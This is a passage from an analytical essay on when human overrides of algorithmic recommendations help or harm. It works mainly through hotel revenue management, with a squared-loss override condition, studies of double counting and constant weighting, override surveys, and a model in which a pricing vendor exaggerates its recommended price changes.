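Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue instead that the lack of an effect in the trial and the fading influence in Virginia should calm fears that these tools cause automation bias. The evidence does count against the idea that judges approve whatever the algorithm recommends. But an average over all cases can hide automation bias in the cases where the recommendation is wrong.

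A tool can change many decisions without changing the average outcome. Suppose judges make 200 errors in 1,000 cases without a tool. With it, good recommendations correct 40 of these errors, but bad ones lead judges to make errors in 40 cases they would otherwise have decided correctly. The total is still 200, so a trial that compares error rates finds no effect. In the pathology experiment, 29 switches to a right answer similarly offset most of the 38 switches to a wrong one. In Virginia, the average incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders did not change after the state introduced the score, but sentences rose by about 10% for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted scores and fell by about 7% for the fifth with the lowest.

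The trial could also have missed a modest effect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi say its main outcomes occurred in close to 30% of cases. If the researchers split the cases evenly, a simple comparison of the two halves would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so a tool could cause one extra error in every 33 cases without the trial detecting it.

Evidence that judges follow fewer recommendations over time is no more conclusive. They have fewer chances to follow a wrong one, but they may be rejecting good recommendations and still following bad ones. To find out, researchers would have to look at cases where the recommendation was wrong and compare judges who saw it with judges who did not. In court, they can identify only some of those cases, because they can see whether a released defendant reoffends but not whether a jailed defendant would have done so if released.

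## When an override helps and when it harms

The count of the four managers' errors treated every price as either right or wrong, but a manager can also move a price in the right direction and go too far. Suppose the system recommends €140 and the best price is €150. A manager who enters €155 improves on the system's price, while one who enters €170 makes it worse, although both correctly saw that €140 was too low.

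### The one-half condition

Let e be the best price minus the recommendation, and let d be the manager's change to the recommendation. Accepting the recommendation leaves an error of e, and overriding it leaves an error of e − d. If the loss is the square of the error, the override changes the loss by

(e − d)² − e² = d² − 2ed

Over many overrides, the average change in the loss is

E[d²] − 2E[ed]

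where E stands for the average. Overriding helps if this is negative, which means that

b = E[ed] / E[d²] > ½

For a single override, b is e/d. The manager who enters €155 has a b of 10/15, or 0.67, and the one who enters €170 has a b of 10/30, or 0.33. A price of €160 gives a b of 10/20, or 0.5, because €160 is as far above the best price as €140 is below it.

Squared error is a fairly good measure of the revenue lost to a wrong price. Suppose a hotel sells 120 − p/2 rooms at a price of p euros. Its revenue peaks at €7,200, when it charges €120 and sells 60 rooms. It earns €7,150 at €130 and €7,000 at €140, so doubling the pricing error from €10 to €20 quadruples the lost revenue from €50 to €200.

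Suppose the manager's changes have a root mean square of €10, meaning that the average squared change is 100, and b is 0.4. Then E[ed] is 40, and overriding changes the loss by 100 − 80 = +20. The manager knows something useful but makes changes that are too large. If the hotel applied only 40% of each change, the loss would change by 0.16 × 100 − 2 × 0.4 × 40 = −16. At the hotel with the demand curve above, where each unit of squared error costs half a euro, the full overrides lose €10 each on average and the reduced ones gain €8.

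The best fraction to apply is always b, which lowers the loss by b² × E[d²]. The table shows how the result depends on b when the average squared change is 100.

| b | The manager's changes, on balance | Effect of the full change on the loss | Effect of the best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | go in the wrong direction | +140 | 0 (make no change) |
| 0.2 | go much too far | +60 | −4 (apply 20%) |
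| 0.4 | go too far | +20 | −16 (apply 40%) |
| 0.5 | break even | 0 | −25 (apply 50%) |
| 0.8 | go a little too far, but help | −60 | −64 (apply 80%) |
| 1.2 | help, but don't go far enough | −140 | −144 (apply 120%) |

There is some evidence that this kind of correction works. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, found that much of the error in adjusted forecasts was systematic, and that simple models relating the error to the adjustment could correct it and substantially improve accuracy. But a hotel would have to hide the correction from its managers, because a manager who learns that only 40% of each change takes effect can cancel the correction by entering a change two and a half times as large.

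Large changes dominate b because it depends on squares. Suppose a manager overrides ten prices. Nine recommendations are €5 too low, and the manager corrects each one exactly. The tenth is right, but the manager raises it by €30. The total loss rises from 225 to 900, and b is only 0.2.

### When pricing too high costs more

Pricing a room €10 too low loses €10, but pricing it €10 too high can leave it empty and lose the whole price. When demand is uncertain, this lowers the best price, so e has to be the distance to the price with the smallest expected loss. A system that doesn't account for the cost of empty rooms will recommend prices that are too high, and a manager who routinely cuts them may be right.

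The asymmetry also changes how much a manager can safely adjust the recommended price. Suppose pricing too high does four times the harm of pricing too low by the same amount. If the recommendation is €10 too low, the manager can raise it by up to €15 without making the outcome worse, compared with €20 when the losses are equal. If it is €10 too high, the manager can cut it by up to €30. The ratio of the error to the adjustment, e/d, therefore has to exceed two thirds for an increase to help, but only one third for a cut. If pricing too high is h times as harmful, the two thresholds are √h/(1 + √h) and 1/(1 + √h).

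These thresholds apply to individual overrides. No single value of b separates good from bad overrides across a whole season, because the result depends on how often the manager ends up on the expensive side. The hotel would have to add up the losses.

### Counting the same information twice

If the recommendation already makes the best use of everything the manager knows, the manager cannot predict whether it is too high or too low, so E[ed] and b are both zero. A manager who changes prices by €10 on a hunch then adds 100 to the loss on average, even if half the changes go in the right direction.

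Overrides usually help when people have information the algorithm lacks, but they can also help without it. Willemain (1989) asked 12 people to adjust statistical forecasts on a graph. The data were artificial, so the participants had no outside knowledge of them. Their adjustments had little effect on nearly optimal forecasts and improved less accurate ones. People can therefore help when an algorithm has made poor use of its own data, although 12 is a very small sample. The lack of harm to good forecasts fits the formula if people changed them only slightly.

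How much private information people have depends largely on what they are predicting. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do. It points out that when people do worse than machines, they are often predicting something about somebody else, such as a defendant or a patient. Someone predicting how much they will enjoy a film knows things that ratings don't record. A hotel manager is predicting what strangers will pay, so most of their advantage over the algorithm must come from particular facts, such as a phone call from a coach company.

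Even a manager with such facts can do harm by also counting information the algorithm has already used. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model this mistake in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* and call it correlation neglect. The person treats the recommendation as independent of what they know, although both draw partly on the same evidence.

In a simplified version of their model, this can turn useful knowledge into a harmful override. Suppose there are many independent clues to the best price, each with an expected loss (average squared error) of 1,000 when used alone. A system that averages ten clues has an expected loss of 100. The manager has four clues, but the system has already used three of them. Averaging in only the fourth would lower the loss to about 91. If the manager treats all four as new and averages them with the system's ten, the manager counts three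 clues twice and raises the loss to about 102. In this example, b is about 0.44.

The same habit would have helped if the system had been weaker. Had it averaged only five clues, including the three it shares with the manager, the manager's override would have lowered the loss from 200 to about 185. As the system improves, the manager's private clue matters less, but the manager still double counts the shared ones. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually does better than a person with an AI if the AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. The second condition matters because, in their model, a person who allows for the shared evidence always benefits from the AI.

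Double counting can also make people far too sure. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both flag the patient based on independent evidence, it is 83.1%. But if both read the same evidence in the same way, the probability is still 6.5%, because the second flag adds no information.

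Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the finding of Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz that radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not account for the correlation between their own information and the AI's predictions.

### Private information and a constant weight

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, tested what people do when they sometimes know something the algorithm doesn't. They expected people to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, with the same weights whether or not they had valuable private information. They call this *naive advice weighting*. It leads to double counting, because a person's own prediction rests partly on facts the algorithm has already used.

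Suppose that on one night in 20 the manager knows of a cancellation that makes the best price €40 lower than the recommendation. On the other 19 nights the recommendation is right, but the manager's own price would be €20 too high or too low. A manager who always sets the price halfway between the recommendation and their own estimate makes only half of the €40 cut needed on the first night and misses the right price by €10 on each of the others. Total squared error over the 20 nights rises from 1,600 to 2,300, and b is about 0.35.

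Even the best constant weight on the manager's own price, about 17%, lowers the loss only to about 1,320. Cutting the price by €40 on the night of the cancellation and leaving the other 19 nights' prices alone would eliminate the loss.

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their prediction in an online experiment in which participants forecast demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's forecasts. As predicted, participants tended to give the algorithm's forecasts a constant weight. They followed the algorithm too closely when their private information was valuable and not closely enough when it wasn't, which increased their prediction error by 20–61%.

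In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told participants which features the algorithm used. This reduced prediction error by 25% and helped even if the algorithm was otherwise a black box. A third experiment steered participants away from averaging, so that they would depart from the algorithm only because of their private information. This reduced error by 34%.

The second experiment is the most direct evidence that double counting matters, because a list of the algorithm's features gives people no new information about demand for a product but helps them work out which of their own facts are private. The size of the improvements is also plausible. Completely removing a bias that increases error by 20–61% would reduce error by 17–38%, so both interventions may have removed a good part of it. This comparison is rough because it combines separate experiments.

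Using a constant weight can be reasonable. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, describe earlier work on people who receive advice from another person, which found that averaging the two people's estimates usually did better than trying to pick the better one. But averaging works badly when a person has no new information on most days and decisive information on a few.

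Ideally, the person would override only when their judgement is better than the algorithm's. Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, show that always choosing whichever of the two has the lower expected loss is the best rule under their assumptions, but they doubt that people combine advice this way in practice. In the hotel example, the manager would have to recognise the one night in 20 without mistaking any other night for it.

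### Noise, overconfidence and other goals

A manager who overrides on the right nights can still enter the wrong amount, and overriding stops helping once the random error in the changes is as large as the part justified by the manager's information. Suppose the justified part has a root mean square of €8 and the random error has a root mean square of €6. The average squared change is 64 + 36 = 100, b is 0.64, and overriding lowers the loss by 28. If the justified part is €6 and the error is €8, the changes are just as large on average, but b is 0.36 and overriding raises the loss by 28.

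Some of this noise comes from people finding explanations for random variation. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, observed company forecasters who explained every movement in a sales graph, including the random ones. A manager who sees two quiet Fridays and decides the town is losing its appeal may be doing the same.

The question an organisation asks can also affect the noise in people's judgements. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compare asking people for a complete forecast with asking how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it hasn't used. They prove that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. A manager who has to produce a complete price can misjudge the season, the day of the week and everything else the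 system already handles, while a manager asked only how much to adjust for the coach company's cancellation has fewer opportunities for error.

Overconfidence makes changes too large even without noise. If the manager always cuts twice as much as the information justifies, for example €20 instead of €10, b is exactly one half and the hotel gains nothing from the information. Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, found in three experiments that people respond much less to information that others discovered than to equally relevant information that they discovered themselves, even when they see the other person's information with their own eyes. Those experiments involved other people rather than algorithms, but Agarwal and Moehring (2025) report that people also responded too little to AI predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own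 information and less because they underestimated the AI.

Some overrides harm the organisation because the person making them has a different goal. A manager who likes a full hotel may cut every price by €10, including those that were already right. The cuts bring in more guests, as the manager intended, but b is zero or worse when the hotel measures e by revenue. Other people may just want to look useful. Fildes and Goodwin thought that some forecasters made slight changes to show that they were still doing their job.

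However, a different goal isn't always a worse one, as with the judges in Virginia who were lenient with young defendants. Fildes and Goodwin also describe retail forecasters who might raise a demand forecast from 500 units to 550 to avoid running out of stock. The raised figures looked very inaccurate as forecasts of likely demand, but the forecasters weren't trying to predict likely demand. Still, they had never worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable, so they had no good basis for choosing 550 over 530 or 600. An organisation has to decide what the best decision should achieve before it calculates b.

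### When the algorithm is missing something

An override is most likely to help when the person knows about something that has made the recommendation badly wrong. For example, if an airline strike strands 200 passengers in town this afternoon, a hotel manager may hear of it hours before it shows up in the bookings. Until then, the recommended room price is much too low, and even a crude increase will probably bring it closer to the best price.

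Data faults can have the same effect. Suppose a booking website stops sending reservations to the hotel's system. Demand appears to have collapsed, so the system recommends €90 for a night that is nearly full. A manager who checks the website's own count can see that €90 is too low. Correcting the booking record would be better than changing one price, because the fault will also distort later recommendations.

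OTexts' *Judgmental adjustments*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, recommends adjusting a forecast only to include important information the model lacks, and says that large adjustments tend to be the most accurate. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2008) also found that larger adjustments to company forecasts tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often damaged it. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that a large change takes some courage, so people tend to make one only with a very good reason. This doesn't mean that a manager with a weak reason should make a bigger change, since doubling the change on the same poor information would halve b.

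An algorithm can also fail because the market no longer resembles the data it was trained on. If a concert arena opens next door, the system may keep recommending prices that suited a quiet street. The manager may know that prices should rise but not by how much, because the manager's experience also predates the arena.

A manager who knows only which way a recommended price is wrong can still improve on it by making a modest change. Suppose the best price is between €10 and €50 above the recommendation, with every amount equally likely. Under squared loss, any increase of less than €20 helps wherever the best price is in that range. An increase of €30 is best on average, and one of more than €60 does harm on average. If an empty room costs the hotel more than an underpriced one, the best increase is below €30.

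## How hotel managers override a revenue management system

A manager who thinks a recommended price is too low can raise the price or change the forecast behind it. An *output override* changes a recommendation, such as a room price, while an *input override* changes the data or forecast used to produce it. Both can lead to the same price for one night, but they affect other nights and later recommendations differently.

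### From bookings to a published price

Airlines developed revenue management, and hotels copied it. The doctoral thesis *Judgmental adjustments in revenue management* (Koupriouchina, 2019) describes a system Marriott built in the mid-1980s that forecast demand daily across its 160,000 rooms.

The process starts with booking data. The hotel school EHL lists past occupancy, seasonality, cancellations, no-shows, events and the pace of new bookings among the inputs. If reservations for an upcoming Saturday have risen from 30 to 45 over the past two weeks, the *pickup* is 15. Comparing that with the pickup for earlier Saturdays, measured the same number of days before arrival, shows whether demand is unusually strong.

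The system then forecasts demand for each arrival date. It may forecast separately for groups, which typically take ten or more rooms a night under a signed agreement, and for *transient* guests, who book individually. It also estimates how many rooms the hotel could sell if its capacity were unlimited, because a full hotel's records don't include the people it turned away.

An optimisation program uses the forecast to choose prices and restrictions, such as a minimum stay. Koupriouchina cites an estimate that cutting forecast error by 20% could add 1% to the revenue the system generates. The manager can change the forecast before the optimisation runs (an input override) or change the price it produces (an output override).

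Someone then approves the price. In the 2021 *Voice of Revenue Managers (VoRM) Benchmarking Study*, by the consultancy ZS and the hotel marketing association HSMAI, 81% of 145 respondents in the US and Canada put all price changes into effect themselves. Another 14% needed approval from the owner or general manager. The hotel then publishes the price on its own website and on booking sites, and the resulting reservations become data for the next forecast.

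### A festival missing from the data

Suppose a hotel has 80 rooms and on an ordinary Saturday in May can sell 120 − p/2 of them at a price of p euros. The system recommends €120 and forecasts that 60 rooms will sell. But a brass band festival that the system has no record of has just moved to the town, and it will add 40 rooms to demand at any price. For simplicity, assume that nobody has booked yet and every guest will pay the same price.

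At €120, guests want 100 rooms, so the hotel fills all 80 it has and earns €9,600. At €160, the best price, it still fills all 80 and earns €12,800.

The manager can use an output override and type in €160. The forecast doesn't change, so it shows a half-empty hotel at that price, and a head housekeeper who plans shifts from it will be short of staff. The recommendation for Friday also stays at €120, although some of the bands arrive a day early. The manager has to notice this and work out Friday's price separately.

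With an input override, the manager adds the festival to the forecast as 40 extra rooms on Saturday and 20 on Friday. The optimisation then recommends €160 for Saturday and €140 for Friday. If the organisers cancel the festival, the manager deletes the event and both prices go back to €120. A €160 price entered by hand stays until somebody remembers to remove it, and on an ordinary Saturday it would cost the hotel €800.

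If the manager enters the festival in the system as an event, the following year's forecast can allow for it. If not, the system may treat the sale of 80 rooms at €160 on a Saturday in May as normal for the season and recommend too high a price for a Saturday with no festival.

This is why practitioners usually prefer input overrides. *Enhancing Revenue Management System Performance through Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Mohammed and Denizci Guillet, 2024) recommends them when there is time for the system to recalculate, and output overrides when speed matters more. A manager who hears about the festival while rooms are selling at €120 should probably raise the price at once, then correct the forecast and remove the manual price.

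How well an input override works depends on how accurate the manager's number is. Suppose the manager remembers charging €200 during another festival and keeps raising the forecast until the system recommends €200, which means adding 60 rooms instead of 40. The hotel sells 60 rooms and earns €12,000, which is more than it would have earned by leaving the price at €120 but €800 less than it could have. The manager chose the price first and made up the demand to justify it, and the false forecast affects everything else that depends on it.

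In some airline systems, the analyst can't see what price an input override leads to. FLYR, which sells an alternative, says analysts typically adjust the expected demand and the software calculates the price later. This makes it harder to aim for a particular price, but also harder to notice a mistake.

### Attacks and other shocks

The festival is an easy case for human intervention because the system lacks information about it. Hospitality Net's *AI Tools in Revenue Management Are Co-Pilots, Not Autopilots* gives a similar example of a conference announced the day before. In other failures that people cite in favour of overrides, though, the algorithm may have measured demand correctly.

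*Application of heuristics to revenue management systems override decision-making* (Mohammed and Denizci Guillet, 2025) describes three cases in which algorithms raised fares during attacks. Uber's algorithm raised fares by 500% during a bombing in New York in 2016 and by 200% during the London Bridge attack in 2017. During the 2019 mosque shooting in Christchurch, Air New Zealand's system raised regional fares from the usual US$89–102 to about US$534.

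When people are trying to leave a city after an attack, a forecast of high demand is accurate, but nothing in the algorithm prevents it from charging them more. If a hotel manager wants to keep the price at €120 for stranded travellers, lowering the forecast would bring the price down, but the hotel would then prepare for too few guests. An output override makes more sense here, as does a maximum price set in advance, which applies even when the manager is unavailable.

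The data used for forecasting need attention later. Jander's *How Airlines Keep Demand Forecasts Accurate in Turbulent Times* recommends censoring data from major disruptions, which means leaving abnormal bookings out of the history that the forecast uses. Jander works for PROS, which sells pricing software, but the advice is sensible because the system could otherwise expect another rush on the anniversary of the attack.

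During the pandemic, the system's forecasts failed because past bookings no longer predicted future ones well. Managers' experience was out of date too, so they had little advantage over the system except when they knew that a border was reopening or a group was cancelling.

None of the three attacks involved a hotel, and people remember them because the prices were shocking. They are good evidence that someone must be able to stop an algorithm quickly, but not much evidence about whether a manager should change the price for an ordinary Tuesday. McGuire, in *Five Revenue Management Pet Peeves You Need to Fix Now*, divides the work roughly this way, leaving routine dates to the system and exceptions to the manager.

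Managers also complain that they are blamed whether or not they override the system. In Revfine's *Should the RMS ever be overruled by human judgement?*, the consultant Fabian Bartnick says software vendors criticise users both for overriding it and for failing to override it when they should have.

### What managers say about their overrides

In *Heuristics and biases in human–algorithm interaction and hotel revenue management override decision-making*, Mohammed and Denizci Guillet (2024) interviewed 20 revenue professionals about how they override their systems. Their 2025 paper also draws on 20 interviews and adds a survey. All 20 interviewees overrode their systems. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet classed 11 as relying mainly on anchoring and nine on overconfidence.

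Anchoring here means adjusting the system's recommendation towards a reference point such as last year's rate or a performance target. This is the reverse of the anchoring in the pathology experiment, where the machine's number influenced the expert. Interviewees who anchored tended to use input overrides, some because company policy favoured this type of override and others because they believed the system would learn from the correction. One said that an output override just puts the system "on hold".

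Interviewees classed as overconfident tended to change prices directly. They distrusted algorithms they couldn't inspect and trusted their own knowledge of the local market. But the classification rests on what people said about themselves, and a manager who claims to know the market better than the system may be right. One of the interviewees quoted on confidence cited a record of good decisions when the system had failed, and that record would need to be checked before calling this overconfidence.

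The same problem appears in the training examples in *Sharpen Your Pricing Skills*, Mohammed and Denizci Guillet's slides for hoteliers. A system recommends $180 for a *shoulder night*, one next to a busy period, and the manager charges $210 because the system "always misses shoulder nights". The slides present this as overconfidence. But if the system does underprice those nights, the manager has found a systematic error. The hotel could use last year's bookings to test whether it does.

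An override is harder to defend when the system recommends $215 for a holiday weekend and the manager enters $245 because the hotel sold out at $249 last year. Last year's bookings are presumably already in the system, so the manager may be counting them twice.

Mohammed and Denizci Guillet recruited survey participants through LinkedIn, conferences and professional associations. Of the 501 people who responded, 172 from 30 countries were eligible and finished. They rated statements about anchoring, overconfidence and *override effectiveness*, meaning how far they believed overrides made the system's output more accurate and reliable. They also rated their hotel's average room rate, occupancy and revenue per available room against those of its competitors.

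The table gives the main results in standard deviations. For example, managers who scored one standard deviation higher on overconfidence reported performance 0.154 standard deviations lower, controlling for the other factors in the model. The last column uses the average rate and occupancy that respondents reported instead of the performance ratings.

| Relationship | With performance ratings | With reported rate and occupancy |
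|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence and performance | −0.154 | −0.178 |
| Anchoring and performance | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Anchoring and override effectiveness | −0.213 | −0.232 |
| Override effectiveness and performance | 0.160 | 0.010 |

Oddly, managers who anchored more reported better performance but less effective overrides. Mohammed and Denizci Guillet suggest that some anchor to comply with company policy or to try things out, which could distort what the system learns. Alternatively, well-run chains may require input overrides and earn more for unrelated reasons, in which case anchoring would be associated with good performance without causing it.

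According to the slides for hoteliers, anchoring improves performance only through effective overrides, but the survey results suggest otherwise. The path through override effectiveness is −0.213 × 0.160, or −0.034, so it slightly reduces the positive association between anchoring and performance. With reported rate and occupancy, this path is close to zero. The paper still describes the 0.010 in the last row as statistically significant, but that estimate would have to be far more precise than any of the others, so the figure may be a misprint.

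The associations are also small. Anchoring and overconfidence each account for less than 5% of the variation in rated performance. The respondents were a convenience sample, 73% of them from five-star hotels and 47% from China, and people interested in overrides were probably more likely to answer. Even the apparently objective figures came from the respondents. Because the survey took place at one time, it can't show whether confident managers hurt performance or whether managers of struggling hotels become more willing to overrule the system. It also doesn't compare input overrides with output overrides, so it doesn't directly support preferring one to the other.

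### Forecasts adjusted by hand

Hotel forecasts are better evidence than managers' opinions because researchers can compare them with the number of rooms the hotel filled. Koupriouchina's thesis includes a study of one five-star hotel in the Netherlands, with 2,043 sets of data that each contain a system forecast, a manager's forecast and the actual occupancy. The thesis also analyses 228,649 adjustments from 1,752 hotels around the world between 2014 and 2017.

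In the largest analysis, *Judgmental Adjustments of Algorithmic Hotel Occupancy Forecasts* (2023), Koupriouchina, van der Rest and Schwartz examined 20,081,973 forecasts from the same 1,752 hotels. They found that more frequent overrides improved forecasts of group demand and forecasts during special events, but worsened forecasts of transient demand.

This is what we would expect from the argument about private information, because a manager may have such information about a coach party or a festival, but rarely about individual travellers on an ordinary night.

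However, managers choose which forecasts to override. If they intervene most often on dates that are hard to predict, frequent overrides will tend to coincide with large errors even when each override helps a little. This could explain some of the apparent harm to transient forecasts. It would also make the results for groups and special events more convincing, because overrides there coincided with better accuracy despite this tendency.

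Leiden University's (2019) summary of the thesis also reports that late adjustments had a more favourable effect on accuracy than early ones. Koupriouchina cites a study by Kimes of about 90 hotels in a North American chain, which found that group forecasts were more accurate at hotels that updated them more often in the month before arrival. By then a group organiser can give firm numbers, whereas six months earlier the manager may be relying on a guess. But the effect of adjustments varied from hotel to hotel, so the averages are a poor guide to how any particular manager's adjustments will affect accuracy.

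The result can also depend on how the hotel measures accuracy, the subject of Koupriouchina's study of the Dutch hotel. Suppose a hotel fills 20 rooms on a quiet night and 100 on a busy one. The system's forecasts are off by 2 and 20 rooms, and the manager's by 6 and 10. The manager's average error is smaller in rooms (8, compared with 11 for the system) but larger as a percentage of rooms filled (20%, compared with 15%). A hotel that cares about revenue would probably prefer the manager's forecasts, because more money is at stake on the busy night.

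Some adjustments have nothing to do with knowledge of the hotel. Schwartz and Cohen (2004), in *Hotel revenue-management forecasting*, gave 57 experienced revenue managers identical computer forecasts on four versions of the same kind of software. Managers with a slow computer and no chart adjusted the forecasts about half as much as those with a fast computer and a chart. The exact ratio is uncertain because each version had only about 14 managers, but the difference can't come from the forecasts. *Subjective estimates of occupancy forecast uncertainty by hotel revenue managers*, a second paper on the same managers, found that how uncertain they felt was unrelated to how accurate their forecasts were. A hotel therefore can't rely on managers' confidence to decide when they should override the system.

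Airline analysts face similar decisions. Concerts, conferences or a new competitor can change demand suddenly, and analysts typically detect these changes with fairly simple alerts (Gatti Pinheiro et al., *Demand change detection in airline revenue management*). An analyst who believes such a change will last can make the forecast respond faster to new bookings (Reuters Events, *Why demand forecasting is a bit like ‘tracking the storm’*). This input override affects many future prices at once.

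Koupriouchina lists five airline studies, published between 1999 and 2016, that found human judgement valuable. Reuters Events' *How to avoid bias when revenue management is a ‘human activity’* warns that analysts often adjust too much in response to outside information. Both can be true, because an adjustment can be too large and still reduce the error.

### Do managers override 40% of recommendations?

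Mohammed and Denizci Guillet's slides for hoteliers state, without a source, that people override more than 40% of revenue management systems' recommendations. The closest match is the survey by ZS and HSMAI, in which the average was 39%, and just over 40% for both hotel brands and management companies. HSMAI also hosted the class that the slides were for, so the survey may well be the source of the claim.

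The survey is weak evidence for a general override rate. Managers estimated how often they overrode price recommendations, and their answers weren't checked against system records. The survey also ran from October to December 2020, when the pandemic had disrupted normal booking patterns. It covers only hotels with a revenue management system, about 17% of hotels worldwide according to a 2019 Skift survey cited in Hospitality Upgrade's *Please Please Get Us Some Automation*.

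Company averages varied widely, from 10% to 63%, although the lowest came from only five respondents and the highest from three. The two companies with the most respondents averaged 55% and 41%. ZS and HSMAI suggest that the quality of systems and training may explain the spread, and they blame both the systems and the managers for the overall rate.

Mohammed and Denizci Guillet's industry report advises hotels to limit overrides to 20% of decisions, to protect the system's accuracy and learning. It doesn't show how that limit was calculated and acknowledges that the industry has no objective measure of whether overrides succeed. The right limit may also vary between hotels. For example, a hotel beside a concert arena might have good reasons to override 30% of prices, while 5% could be too many at a roadside motel with steady demand.

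A 39% override rate doesn't mean that managers accepted the other 61% of recommendations, because they may have left some unanswered. Researchers can measure how often this happens from a hotel's records of recommended and published prices, but not from managers' estimates.

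## What nine hotels lost by leaving prices unchanged

Garcia and colleagues obtained such records from nine European hotels, covering about 14 months. The data contain about 60,000 bookings and almost 6 million daily observations, each giving the recommended and actual price of one room type for one arrival date. The recommendations came from a company that sells revenue management services to hundreds of independent hotels. Eight of the hotels are in resorts and one is in a city. They have about 50 rooms each and are family-run, so pricing takes up only a small part of the manager's week.

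### Most recommendations got no answer

The recommended price of a room on a given date changed about every 7 days, but the actual price changed only about every 35. In conference slides, Garcia and colleagues count over 800,000 changes in recommendations and over 130,000 changes in prices. About two thirds of the price changes matched the recommendation exactly. Managers therefore adopted roughly 11% of recommendations, set a different price in response to about 5%, and left the price unchanged after the other 84% or so. Some recommendations lasted only a few days, so managers could not have acted on all of them. Someone who looked only at price changes would conclude that managers had overridden a third of the recommendations.

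Most of the analysis uses the one-third of observations in which the price initially equaled the recommendation, so any later gap reflects how the manager responded to new recommendations. In this sample, 84% of price changes copied the recommendation exactly, and 95% did when the recommendation had moved by more than 10%. When managers set a price by hand, they passed on only 72.5% of the recommended change on average. If the recommendation rose by €20, for example, they raised the price by about €14.50.

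Managers were more likely to change a price when the recommendation had moved a lot, but even then they usually didn't. They changed the price on fewer than 1% of days when the recommendation had not moved, and on 14% of days when it had moved by more than 10%.

The timing of the price changes suggests that managers often left prices unchanged just because they were busy. One hotel made 47% of its price changes on Tuesdays and almost none on Sundays, and its managers are unlikely to have learned useful things about the market mainly on Tuesdays. At the two largest hotels, recommendations changed much more evenly over the week than prices did.

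Changing prices by hand was also a lot of work. In their earlier paper on the same hotels, Garcia and colleagues calculate that the manager of the median hotel would have to enter 300 prices to update the next two months. Accepting a set of recommendations takes one click, while setting a price means opening another screen and typing it in. Managers often accepted every recommendation for a room type for a whole week, which accounted for 52.2% of all price changes. On days when they did this, they changed 118 prices on average, compared with 73 on other days.

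### Keeping, copying or setting a price

Garcia and colleagues explain this behaviour with a model in which the best change to the current price is

x + y + z

The first part, x, is the information the algorithm has. The second, y, is what comes to mind when the manager looks at the price, for example that the chef is on leave. The third, z, is what the manager can learn only with more work, such as studying bookings and competitors' prices. The manager sees the recommendation without any effort and then has three options.

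| Option | Cost of the manager's time | What the price takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the current price | None | Nothing new |
| Look at the price and copy the recommendation | c₁ | x, with y affecting only the decision to copy |
| Look, do more work and set the price by hand | c₁ + c₂ | x, y and z |

The costs vary from day to day, and the loss from a wrong price depends on the square of the error.

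The company that supplies the recommendations also wants the hotel to earn more, because it advertises its clients' revenue gains. Suppose the algorithm's data justify raising a price from €120 to €130. On the demand curve used earlier, where each unit of squared error costs half a euro, keeping the price at €120 loses €50. If reviewing the price would take €55 worth of the manager's time, the manager sensibly leaves it alone. The company would still prefer the change, because it doesn't pay for the manager's time.

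The algorithm could recommend €132 instead. A manager who believed this would expect to lose €72 by keeping the price at €120, and would therefore look at the recommendation and copy it. The hotel would lose €2 because the recommendation was exaggerated, instead of €50 because the price stayed the same, but the manager would have spent time worth €55 to gain €48.

Exaggerating recommendations stops working once the manager expects it. A manager who assumes every recommended change is 1.2 times as large as it should be reads €132 as €130 and leaves the price alone, as before. But the company can't go back to honest recommendations, because the manager would then read €130 as about €128 and be even less likely to act. In the model's equilibrium, the company keeps exaggerating and the manager keeps discounting. The company limits the exaggeration because managers copy most of the recommendations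 they act on, and copying an exaggerated one sets the wrong price. Garcia and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that using an algorithm to correct a decision maker's behaviour can backfire.

Exaggeration also affects which recommendations managers copy. Suppose the algorithm's data justify €140, the algorithm recommends €144, and the manager has decided to look at the price. Setting the price by hand would take another €60 worth of time but get it exactly right. Copying the recommendation would leave out what the manager could have learned from that extra work, an average loss to the hotel of €18 in this example. The table compares copying €144 with copying an unexaggerated recommendation of €140.

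| What comes to the manager's mind | Price this justifies | Loss from copying €144 | Loss from copying €140 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €140 | €26 | €18 |
| A reason to charge €10 less | €130 | €116 | €68 |
| A reason to charge €10 more | €150 | €36 | €68 |

If the recommendation were €140, the manager would set the price by hand whenever there was a reason to charge more or less, because the €68 lost by not doing so exceeds the €60 of time it takes. If reasons to charge more and less were equally common, the manual prices would average €140 and reflect the full recommended change. With a recommendation of €144, the manager sets the price by hand only when there is a reason to charge less. Manual prices then fall well short of the recommendation, partly because the manager discounts it and partly because the manager copies it when there is a reason to charge more.

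Garcia and colleagues estimate that the system overstated price changes by a factor of about 1.2, after accounting for which prices managers choose to set by hand. Without that adjustment, the pass-through of 72.5% would imply a factor of about 1.4.

The model can also explain why managers copied large changes more often than small ones. Managers needed a reason to look at a price. On a quiet morning, a manager may look into a recommended change of €5 and have time to work out a better price. On a hectic day, only a change of €30 seems worth a look, and the manager has just enough time to accept the recommendation. Large changes are therefore more likely than small ones to get a response from a manager in a hurry. In standard economic models of advice, by contrast, an adviser who makes extreme recommendations loses influence.

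This is worrying because mistakes in large price changes cost the hotel most. It may not be automation bias, though, because price records can't show whether managers had contrary evidence.

### Did the recommendations really exaggerate?

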